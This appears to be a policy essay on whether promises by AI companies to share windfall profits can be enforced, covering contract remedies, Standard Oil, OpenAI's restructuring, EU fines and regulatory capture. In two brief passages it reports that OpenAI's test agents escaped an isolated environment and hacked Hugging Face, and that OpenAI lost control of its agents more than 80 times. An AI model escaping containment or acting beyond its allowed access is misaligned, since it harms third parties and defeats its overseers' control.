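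Shifting profits between subsidiaries would work poorly against a well-drafted Windfall Clause, because it changes which subsidiary reports the profits but not the group's total. O'Keefe and colleagues propose to bind the parent company and count its profits together with those of every subsidiary, wherever they arise. The parent's published accounts should already include the earnings of any subsidiary it controls. Tax collectors had a harder job, because for decades the United States let companies postpone tax on foreign earnings until they brought the money home. A contract doesn't have to include that exception. But a legislature can change the law when it sees a new tax trick, while the distributor has to live with whatever the drafters wrote.

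Paying the money out as dividends shouldn't work either. American companies may pay dividends only out of surplus, which is what remains after their liabilities, including a binding debt to the distributor. The Clause also measures profits before the company pays them out. A company could avoid the obligation more effectively by spending the money before it becomes profit. Profits are what is left after costs, so a company that put nearly all its revenue into research and wages could grow enormously and report no windfall.

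The most serious way to evade the Clause is to sell the AI system that earns the money. O'Keefe and colleagues answer with a hypothetical company, XYZ, whose AI is worth *X* trillion dollars. Shareholders would keep a third of that, and the rest would be paid out under the Clause. The sale price would count as profit, so the Clause would apply to it too. Shareholders would therefore lose on any price below *X* trillion, and directors who accepted a lower price would breach their duties to them.

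The answer assumes that the buyer is a stranger and that everyone knows what the AI is worth. Suppose instead that a controlling shareholder privately believes one unit of the company will soon earn a windfall. The shareholder gets the company to sell the unit to a second company, which never signed the Clause, in exchange for shares in that second company. The first company then distributes those shares to its own shareholders. If the unit's market value is $300 billion and all of it counts as profit, the seller owes about $1.8 billion at the 2020 report's rates. If the unit later earns $2.37 trillion a year, the seller's shareholders own much of a company that owes nothing, whereas the seller would have owed $247 billion a year had it kept the unit.

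In 2014 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds agreed to sell four cigarette brands, including Winston and Kool, to ITG Brands for about $7 billion. ITG hadn't joined Florida's settlement, and after the sale Reynolds stopped paying Florida for those cigarettes. Florida sued, and the courts made Reynolds keep paying as if it had never sold the brands. The ruling was worth $92 million immediately and about $30 million a year, according to *AG Moody Wins Tobacco Case Securing $90M* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2020). Minnesota won a similar case (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2019).

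Reynolds then had to recover the money from ITG, and did so in December 2025, more than ten years after the sale closed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Delaware High Court Orders ITG to Pay Reynolds $251 Million* (2025). This is good evidence that judges will look past a sale that would defeat a contract's purpose. But anyone could see that smokers were still buying the same brands, and count how many cigarettes were sold. With an unreleased AI system, the distributor might not know that a sale had happened, and it would have to persuade a judge that the system was worth far more than the price.

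### What an English court would award

If the company breaks the contract, the distributor needs a court to order a useful remedy. English law matters here because Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's analysis of the proposal, concludes that useful remedies would often be unavailable and that this is the hardest problem to fix. The student warns that the analysis might contain mistakes and asks experienced lawyers to check it, but its main steps rest on established English rules.

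The amount owed is hard to establish mainly when the company breaks its promise before the windfall arrives. A company that refused to pay after making windfall profits would owe a sum that could be calculated from those profits. But if a company sold its most promising system before making such profits, the distributor would have to sue for the loss of payments that might never have come due.

English courts award damages that put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The damages cover only losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as a likely enough result of a breach. Courts normally value the loss at the date of the breach. If the loss depends on uncertain events, the judge estimates the chance that it would have happened and reduces the award to match, but awards nothing if that chance is only "remote speculation".

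Suppose a windfall would bring the distributor $247 billion a year for ten years, and the company privately puts the chance of a windfall at 50%. Ignoring interest, the company expects to pay about $1.2 trillion. If it broke the contract, a sceptical judge who put the chance at 1% would award about $25 billion in damages, and one who found the windfall fanciful would award nothing. The company would do better to break the contract and pay any damages, which economists call efficient breach. The distributor would have to prove that the judge's estimate was too low, but the company would hold most of the evidence.

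The alternative is specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Judges grant it only when damages would be inadequate, typically because the contract concerns something irreplaceable, such as land. The Clause is a promise to pay money, so a judge may well find damages adequate, even if they turn out to be tiny. Judges also refuse specific performance when the claimant has given nothing in return for the promise, or when it would force the defendant to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. An innocent buyer of the AI system could therefore keep it, though a sham buyer that the seller set up to avoid the contract would not have this protection.

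The distributor could seek an injunction to forbid a breach in advance, but only if it knew what was coming, and a company can transfer the rights to an AI system in an instant. English insolvency law also allows courts to undo some sales meant to cheat creditors, but the distributor would have to show that the company received significantly less than the system was worth. To do that, it would again have to convince a judge that a windfall was likely.

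One proposed fix is for both sides to agree in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the company cannot later claim otherwise. This may run into the rule against penalties. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts will not enforce a clause if its penalty for breach is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. A judge might see a charity claiming billions for the loss of payments that would probably never have come due, after giving the company little in exchange. The student thought the clause would probably fail. That may be too pessimistic, because the clause only settles a question of fact and most penalty cases concern a fixed sum. No court has ruled on a similar clause.

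Another repair is to have a panel of experts, whom both sides choose in advance, make the estimate instead of the judge. Courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the company would try to appoint experts who doubted AI would make much money, and it would know more about its own prospects than any of them. If it thought the panel's estimate was too low, it could still break the contract at a profit.

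The distributor can improve its chance of specific performance by giving something in return for the company's promise, such as running charitable programmes or publicising the company's donations. A deed, a formal document that binds without anything in return, would let the distributor sue for damages but wouldn't be enough for specific performance. A clause naming specific performance as the main remedy probably wouldn't bind a judge, but it might discourage the company from breaching the contract. The student also recommended that the company promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts sometimes treat shares as irreplaceable.

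Preventing a breach looks more promising than calculating damages after one. American law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, and O'Keefe and colleagues rely on it to stop companies from shuffling profits between subsidiaries. English courts rarely imply such a duty and tend to read even an express one narrowly, so *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends listing specific forbidden acts. For example, the company could promise a day's notice before it gives anyone rights in its AI in exchange for shares, which would cover the sale to a friendly company described above. That would give the distributor time to ask for an injunction. The company could still hide the sale, but a judge wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a windfall to see that it had broken the rule. The contract could also use a foreign law that takes good faith more seriously, if the companies agreed.

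A company facing a bill of hundreds of billions would also have every reason to argue that its promise was illegal under English competition law. If several developers signed and publicised their commitments, a regulator could treat this as signalling to one another that they would compete less hard, and the contracts would then be void. The student thought this interpretation a stretch, but still advised developers to avoid loudly publicising that they had signed. That advice is awkward because public goodwill is one of the main benefits of signing.

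## Standard Oil, OpenAI and the power of the state that charters a company

The government that chartered a company starts from a stronger position against it than a private party, such as a distributor suing over a broken contract. This is because the company can own property, sign contracts and shield its shareholders from its debts only with that government's permission.

In the United States, the government that charters a company is usually a state, and modern corporate statutes let the state change a charter's terms after granting it. The state's attorney general can demand documents with a subpoena. If a company abuses its powers, the attorney general can bring a *quo warranto* suit (Latin for "by what authority"), which forces the company to justify what it is doing. The court can forbid the conduct or, in extreme cases, revoke the charter and dissolve the company. The dissolved company's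 assets go first to its creditors, and shareholders take whatever is left.

### Ohio's suit against Standard Oil

Ohio chartered John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil Company in 1870, and within about ten years Rockefeller and his partners controlled around 90% of American oil refining through some forty companies in several states. Companies generally couldn't own shares in one another at the time, so in January 1882 the owners handed their shares to nine trustees in New York, who ran the companies as one business. In return, the owners received certificates that paid dividends.

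In May 1890 Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, asked the state's supreme court to revoke Standard Oil of Ohio's charter because the company had let outsiders take control of it. The court agreed in March 1892 that the company had broken the law by joining the Standard Oil trust, a scheme to create a monopoly. It ordered the company to leave the trust but refused to revoke the charter, because Ohio law gave the state only five years to ask for that and the trust was already eight years old when Watson sued.

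The trustees announced within weeks that they would wind up the trust, but took years to do it. Each owner had to swap certificates for shares in twenty separate companies. Rockefeller and his closest partners did so quickly, and their majority of the shares in every company gave them the same control as before. Roughly half the certificates had still not been exchanged years later. In November 1897 a new attorney general, Frank Monnett, asked the court to hold the company in contempt for disobeying the 1892 order. The company refused to hand over its books, and the case ended without a finding of contempt in 1900, after Monnett had left office.

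By then the order hardly mattered, because New Jersey had changed its law to let its companies own shares in companies chartered anywhere. It did so partly to attract the fees that large companies paid. In June 1899 Standard Oil of New Jersey raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its own shares for those of the other companies, becoming a legal holding company that replaced the illegal trust.

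Ohio had a valid claim, an honest court and a judgment in its favour, but it could not enforce the judgment because its court could give orders to only one Ohio company. The people who controlled that company, and most of what they owned, were outside the state.

### The federal break-up

The Sherman Act, a federal law of 1890, prohibits companies from monopolising trade between states, whichever state chartered them. In 1904 the US Supreme Court broke up Northern Securities, a railway holding company whose New Jersey charter was no defence. The federal government sued Standard Oil in November 1906. A lower court ordered a break-up in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on May 15, 1911. Standard Oil of New Jersey had six months to give up its shares in 33 subsidiaries.

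The government won its case completely, but Standard Oil's owners became much richer. The parent company gave its shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders, so Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the parent, now owned about a quarter of each of the 34 companies. Their share prices rose sharply in the following year, partly because Americans were buying cars and partly because investors could see for the first time how much the subsidiaries earned. Rockefeller's fortune was about $900 million in 1913, roughly three times its value before the break-up, according to his biographer Ron Chernow.

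Breaking up a company could wipe out its windfall debt. If a court split the company in the earlier example, with profits of $2.37 trillion, into 34 equal parts, each would earn about $70 billion. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits below $118 billion, so the $247 billion bill would fall to zero. A clause could prevent this by adding the successors' profits together, but its drafters would have to think of that decades in advance.

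The federal government succeeded where Ohio had failed mainly because Standard Oil couldn't leave its jurisdiction without leaving the American market. The government also had more money than the company. Federal revenue was about $595 million in 1906, seven times Standard Oil's earnings of about $83 million. Federal revenue today would be only a little over twice the income of a company with $2.37 trillion in profits.

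The victory also came 21 years after Ohio first sued. By then, new rivals such as Gulf and Texaco had cut Standard Oil's share of refining to about two-thirds. The case therefore shows that a large jurisdiction can break up a company past its peak, but it is weaker evidence that one can break up a company whose lead is still growing.

### What OpenAI promised in order to restructure

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to free its commercial business from the nonprofit's control. Because the law limits what nonprofits can do with their assets, the plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is chartered, and California, where it operates, at least did not object. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware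 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that in this case the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so an official elected in a state of about a million people represents all eight billion people in the world.

OpenAI dropped the original plan after both attorneys general pressed it to. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for commitments from the company. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints those directors. On safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow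 it.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI adds ways to check on these arrangements. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own special shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review any of these steps at OpenAI's expense, a modest version of the fee-shifting proposed for the Windfall Clause. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

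These legal rights are real but narrower than they sound. The attorney general is entitled to notice of a change but can't veto it, and would have to persuade a judge to stop it. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it, and it leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up the nonprofit's special shares, and with them its control. Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum. Members of the public can't enforce it, and a future attorney general could agree to end it.

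Restructuring also ended an earlier promise that resembled the Windfall Clause. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and everything above the investors' caps was to go to the nonprofit. The new company has ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In place of its claim to the excess, the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, plus a right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

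Whether that was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. Let *C* be the total that investors and staff could have taken under the caps, and *V* the company's eventual value. Under the old terms, in a simplified version, the nonprofit got nothing until *V* passed *C* and then got everything above it. The new terms give it 0.26*V* from the start. The two are equal when

$$V - C = 0.26V, \qquad V \approx 1.35\,C$$

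If *C* were, for illustration, $1 trillion, the nonprofit would do better under the new terms until OpenAI was worth $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new ones, before any extra shares. The nonprofit gained a better position if OpenAI has ordinary success and gave up most of its claim on a windfall. Both attorneys general reviewed the deal, and Delaware hired an investment bank to help, so they did not overlook the money. But officials who have the power to enforce a promise usually also have the power to trade it away.

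### A year of enforcement

OpenAI had one year to ensure that at least two members of the nonprofit's board, including the head of the safety committee, did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, concedes that this met the requirement but not its intent, since the other nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. (California's text calls for one "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone already there in 2025. Delaware's version has no such word, and even the critics haven't pressed the point.)

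The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly, although the same critics argue that it does. Such a condition would be sensible, but one clause rules out any understandings beyond the written text, so the attorneys general can't enforce it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the Delaware Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena is an early step that demands evidence but does not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing.

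California has gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent a subpoena in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company and the Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has cooperated with his office. It also says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

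If Bonta's account is right, the dispute is stuck on proving a breach, where a company has the greatest natural advantage. OpenAI itself told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and outsiders would struggle to count such incidents, let alone explain them.

Bonta's two claims don't depend on the 2025 agreement, and they carry remedies that it lacks. He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists court orders to change how OpenAI operates, surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one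 violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each Californian misled by OpenAI's statements, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion. The court hasn't ruled on anything yet.

California could have brought this suit even if it had never signed an agreement with OpenAI, because any state can enforce its consumer law against a company that does business there. Other states are bringing their own suits. Lyn (2026) reported that 42 attorneys general had jointly subpoenaed the company in June, and that at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT users by November. The chartering state also has a say over how the company governs itself and can speak for a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Private claimants have had difficulty representing those beneficiaries. In May 2026, a court dismissed the suit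 by Elon Musk, an early donor, because he had filed too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### Governments that did not charter the company

Texas punished Standard Oil even though it had not chartered any part of it. The state sued Waters-Pierce, a Missouri company that Standard Oil controlled, for breaking Texas antitrust law. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1909, and Waters-Pierce paid about $1.8 million and lost the right to do business in Texas. A government that did not charter a company can't dissolve it, but it can seize any of the company's assets within its reach and bar it from the local market.

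Brazil did both to X, Elon Musk's social network, in 2024. Alexandre de Moraes, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Musk refused, and in August X closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with no local representative to hold responsible. On August 30 Moraes ordered internet providers to block X nationwide. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, to cover X's unpaid fines. Starlink first said it wouldn't block X, but then did.

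X gave in within weeks. It blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid fines of about 28.6 million reais, a little over $5 million. Moraes lifted the ban on October 8, after 39 days.

Moraes could enforce the ban without X's cooperation because he gave his orders to telecoms companies and banks, which had far more to lose in Brazil than X did. The freeze on Starlink's accounts was more controversial. SpaceX and X were separate companies with different shareholders at the time (X has since become part of SpaceX), and many legal systems would not have allowed the freeze. Still, X's defeat is some of the best recent evidence that a country can make a rich and openly defiant company obey even when it has no charter, headquarters or data centre to threaten.

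The orders concerned X's conduct in Brazil, though, and X wanted Brazilian users. A windfall distributor would want a share of an AI company's worldwide profits. A company that kept its best AI for internal use, or earned little in Brazil, could accept a ban there and lose almost nothing. The ban on X was also bearable for Brazil because Brazilians could switch to other social networks within days.

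The European Union relies more on fines and sets a maximum in advance. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling rises to 7% for practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation.

Revenue is easier to measure than profit and harder to hide, but a fine based on revenue takes a smaller share of a company's profits the higher its profit margin is. If profits are a fraction *m* of revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue takes 0.03/*m* of profits.

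| Profit as a share of revenue | 3% fine as a share of profit | 7% fine as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 23% |
| 60% | 5% | 12% |

The company with $2.37 trillion in profits would have revenue of about $3.95 trillion at a 60% margin. The Commission could fine it at most about $118 billion, less than half of what it would owe in one year under the Windfall Clause. If breaking a rule were worth more than 5% of its profits, it could pay the fine and still gain.

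Fast growth weakens the ceiling further, because the ceiling is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. In the first nine months of 2026 the company took in that much roughly every 27 hours. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but the penalty for refusing is another fine under the same 3% ceiling. These fines would still hurt AI developers that are losing money, as most are now, but they would hurt least if a developer were making the very large profits that windfall promises cover.

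### Promises not to move

Standard Oil's owners escaped Ohio law by moving their holdings under New Jersey law. Changing a company's legal home is now routine. Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas in June 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package. The move required little more than a shareholder vote and paperwork.

States also have reasons to welcome companies that relocate. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* (2026) puts Delaware's income from company fees at nearly $2 billion a year, about a third of its budget, and names Nevada and Texas as its rivals. Delaware has drafted a law for a new type of company that would be run by AI systems and give its owners extra protection from liability. In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*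 (2026), state legislator Frank Burns said he saw the plan as a way to bring in more fees by offering a liability shield. He also thought the federal government could destroy this business by taking over corporate law. That would repeat the move from Ohio's courts to the Sherman Act, because one jurisdiction would cover every place the company would want to go.

Until then, one answer is a domicile covenant, a contract term in which a company promises not to move its legal home or headquarters unless it meets certain conditions. Lenders already use something similar. An American company's bonds often bar it from merging into another company unless that company takes on the debt and has its legal home in the United States.

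OpenAI's promise to stay in California is only weakly binding. Bonta announced a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California" in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But the clause is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission. A board that believed moving would serve the mission could argue that the clause allowed it to leave after 21 days' notice. The clause also covers only the headquarters. Nothing in the memorandum specifically forbids OpenAI from replacing its Delaware charter with a Texas one, although Delaware secured its own right to notice of significant governance changes.

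A stronger covenant would require the claimant's consent, make any successor liable for the original promise, and have the company accept the old court's authority wherever it moved. Like a promise to give notice before selling an AI system, it would spare the judge from estimating future profits. English judges are reluctant to order a company to carry out a contract, but they are generally willing to stop one from doing what it expressly promised not to do. Three weeks' notice is probably enough time to ask for such an order.

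The covenant needs a consequence that takes effect before the company leaves. When a borrower breaks a bond covenant, lenders can usually demand the whole debt at once, but a company that hasn't yet made windfall profits owes the distributor nothing. The parties could agree on a sum payable on departure, but a court might treat it as an unenforceable penalty.

The effect of a move depends on where the company goes. American states must enforce one another's court judgments, so a move from California to Texas would change which officials supervise the company but not whether a claimant could collect. A move abroad could put the company's legal home and bank accounts under courts that don't have to enforce American judgments. Moving its data centres abroad would take years, and in the meantime a claimant with a judgment could seize any that the company owned rather than rented from a cloud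 provider.

Legislatures can refuse to recognise a company's move abroad. Since 2004 American tax law has treated some companies that move their legal home abroad as still American, chiefly when the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent and the group does little business in its new country. A windfall contract could use a similar test to bind any company that ended up with the same owners and AI. But the foreign parent would not have signed the contract, so the distributor might have to persuade a foreign court to apply it, whereas the tax authority can seize the group's American assets.

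If a company is tied to one place, the state there can tax it more heavily or order it to serve the state's own interests because the company can't leave, and the money would come out of what the company could pay to the rest of the world. A covenant could address this by listing several countries with reliable courts and letting the company move among them.

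## Influence over regulators and legislators

A company that promises never to leave a state stays within reach of its courts, but someone has to bring a case, and an attorney general with the power to sue may decide not to. Legislators can also repeal the law that created the duty. Federal legislators might even cancel a private contract, because the clause of the US Constitution that stops states from interfering with existing contracts doesn't apply to Congress. Scholars call it regulatory capture when an industry's own efforts cause regulation to serve the industry instead of the public.

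### How an industry outbids the public

The best-known explanation is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it.

Stigler argued that only a government may lawfully force people to do things, and that an industry can profit from this power through subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hamper substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought limits on competitors were usually worth more than cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although he estimated the industry would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners preferred quotas because a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have claimed a share.

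Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Spread over roughly 205 million Americans, $5 billion came to under $25 a year each, too little to justify studying oil policy. Voters also can't vote on oil quotas alone, because they elect representatives who decide hundreds of questions. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes rich enemies of them all and gains few grateful voters.

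The industry then pays for what it wants with the two things a political party needs, votes and resources. Resources include campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. Stigler suspected that so many politicians were lawyers because companies could reward them legally by hiring their firms. (Many members of the British Parliament had a simpler arrangement with the East India Company, since they owned its shares.)

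A windfall would make this imbalance extreme. Companies in an ordinary industry struggle to share the cost of lobbying, because those that contribute nothing still benefit. A single AI company that owed $247 billion a year wouldn't have this problem. The whole 2024 federal election, including the presidential race, cost about $16 billion, less than 7% of that amount. The beneficiaries would be owed about $30 each a year, and some 96% of them couldn't vote in an American election.

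Stigler tested his theory on state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where trains carried goods over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where more roads were well surfaced. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But a legislator who cared only about the public would also keep heavy trucks off bad roads. A rule in Texas and Louisiana is stronger evidence. A truck that served one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, while a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

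### What someone has to prove

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it, but almost every rule makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a much stricter test. Someone who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires, precisely enough that the account could be shown to be wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

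The test covers the weakening of rules as well as their creation. Stigler worried mainly about established companies that use regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think companies now more often try to get rules relaxed or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. A company trying to avoid a windfall payment would want relaxed or unenforced rules, and it could get them without bribing anyone. An official may fear the company's lawyers and political friends, or may have dealt with its staff for so long that their view of the world seems obvious.

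Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule brings the public benefits of *B* at a cost of *K*, and the industry's influence makes the public worse off by *C*. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call capture weak if the public still does better with the rule than without it. In the simplest version, capture becomes strong when

$$C > B - K$$

If a rule has benefits of $10 billion and costs $4 billion, capture is weak as long as it costs the public less than the rule's $6 billion net benefit. Weak capture is a reason to repair the existing rule or agency, while strong capture is a reason to abolish the rule or start again with a new agency. A regulator that excused an AI company from a third of its windfall debt would be doing its job badly, but closing the regulator would leave the beneficiaries worse off.

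Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture may be too strict. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that perhaps no case passes it without controversy, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that the test may miss some real cases, but think false alarms are more common.

### Two airlines' worth of suspicion and one confession

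Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, as the case that probably comes closest to proven regulatory capture. Stigler noted that by 1971 the board hadn't admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938. In 1975 a senior Justice Department official told the Senate that such agencies generally used their discretion to help the companies they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss find that the last element of capture, that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy, is still unproven.

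In 2019 Ohio's legislature passed House Bill 6, which made electricity customers across the state pay for a bailout worth about $1.3 billion, mostly for two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of Ohio's House, in return for help with the bill. Some of the money went toward defeating a petition for a referendum on repealing the law. The company also admitted paying $4.3 million to a firm owned by the man who was about to become the state's chief utility regulator. FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty, and in 2023 a jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy.

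Supporters of the bill could still argue that Ohio needed the carbon-free electricity, so whether it served the public interest is open to debate. But FirstEnergy's intent and actions are not in doubt. The bailout was worth about twenty times what the company spent to get it. The evidence emerged only because federal investigators, who didn't answer to Ohio's politicians, could tap phones and demand records.

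David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure when the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band in 1927. For decades, historians had seen the decision as capture, assuming that existing broadcasters had quietly arranged it to keep out competitors, because a narrow band meant fewer stations. Broadcasters had no need to apply improper pressure, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision. A wider band would have made receivers more expensive and could have made reception worse.

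### Research on AI companies and policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI makes regulatory capture easier because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens could also capture a central AI regulator.

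For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some issues and away from others. These interviews show what experts worry about, but not how often agenda-setting happens or whether it changes any rules.

American agencies that plan a rule usually have to invite written comments from the public, and a company might overwhelm them with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did in comments of the same length.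 Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture an agency.

That is reassuring about one of the most visible forms of influence. But the study didn't measure whether agencies did what the comments asked, or cover private meetings, job offers or campaign money. A company with direct access to the head of an agency has little need to make its case in footnoted comments.

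### The 2026 elections

Campaign money is easier to trace. Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, tried to influence the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, wants stricter rules. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

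| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The totals add up to at least $117 million, slightly more than the headline's $110 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million and crypto's part at $170 million, which leaves only about $80 million for AI. The counts probably differ in what they include, since the $63 million is Public First's own figure and may cover spending that doesn't appear in federal filings.

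Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it seems because many of its candidates were in safe seats. It copied this approach from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which by White's count won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future and its allies spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other general-election contest, but their candidate, the Republican Darline Graham, lost the seat in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of what they spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Republicans they backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

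Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary in June. His defeat is the best evidence that the industry can punish a legislator, but Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him, so the industry's spending can't fully explain the loss. Two other legislators behind state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

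Winning races may not have been Leading the Future's main purpose. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the group wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI at all, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Any success would be hard to measure, because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. The election results should have made the threat less frightening. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and Democrats won control of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates who campaigned successfully against data centres, but it also reports a strong national swing to the Democrats, which would have beaten some of the industry's candidates regardless of their views on AI.

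Voters noticed all this, contrary to Stigler's reasoning, because electricity bills and a string of AI-enabled hacks made the costs feel less diffuse. A dispute over whether a company must pay its windfall to a global charity would probably attract far less attention.

### Colorado's rewritten law

In 2024 Colorado passed what many called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to guard against discrimination, assess their systems' impact and run a risk management programme. Industry and Governor Jared Polis objected almost at once, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

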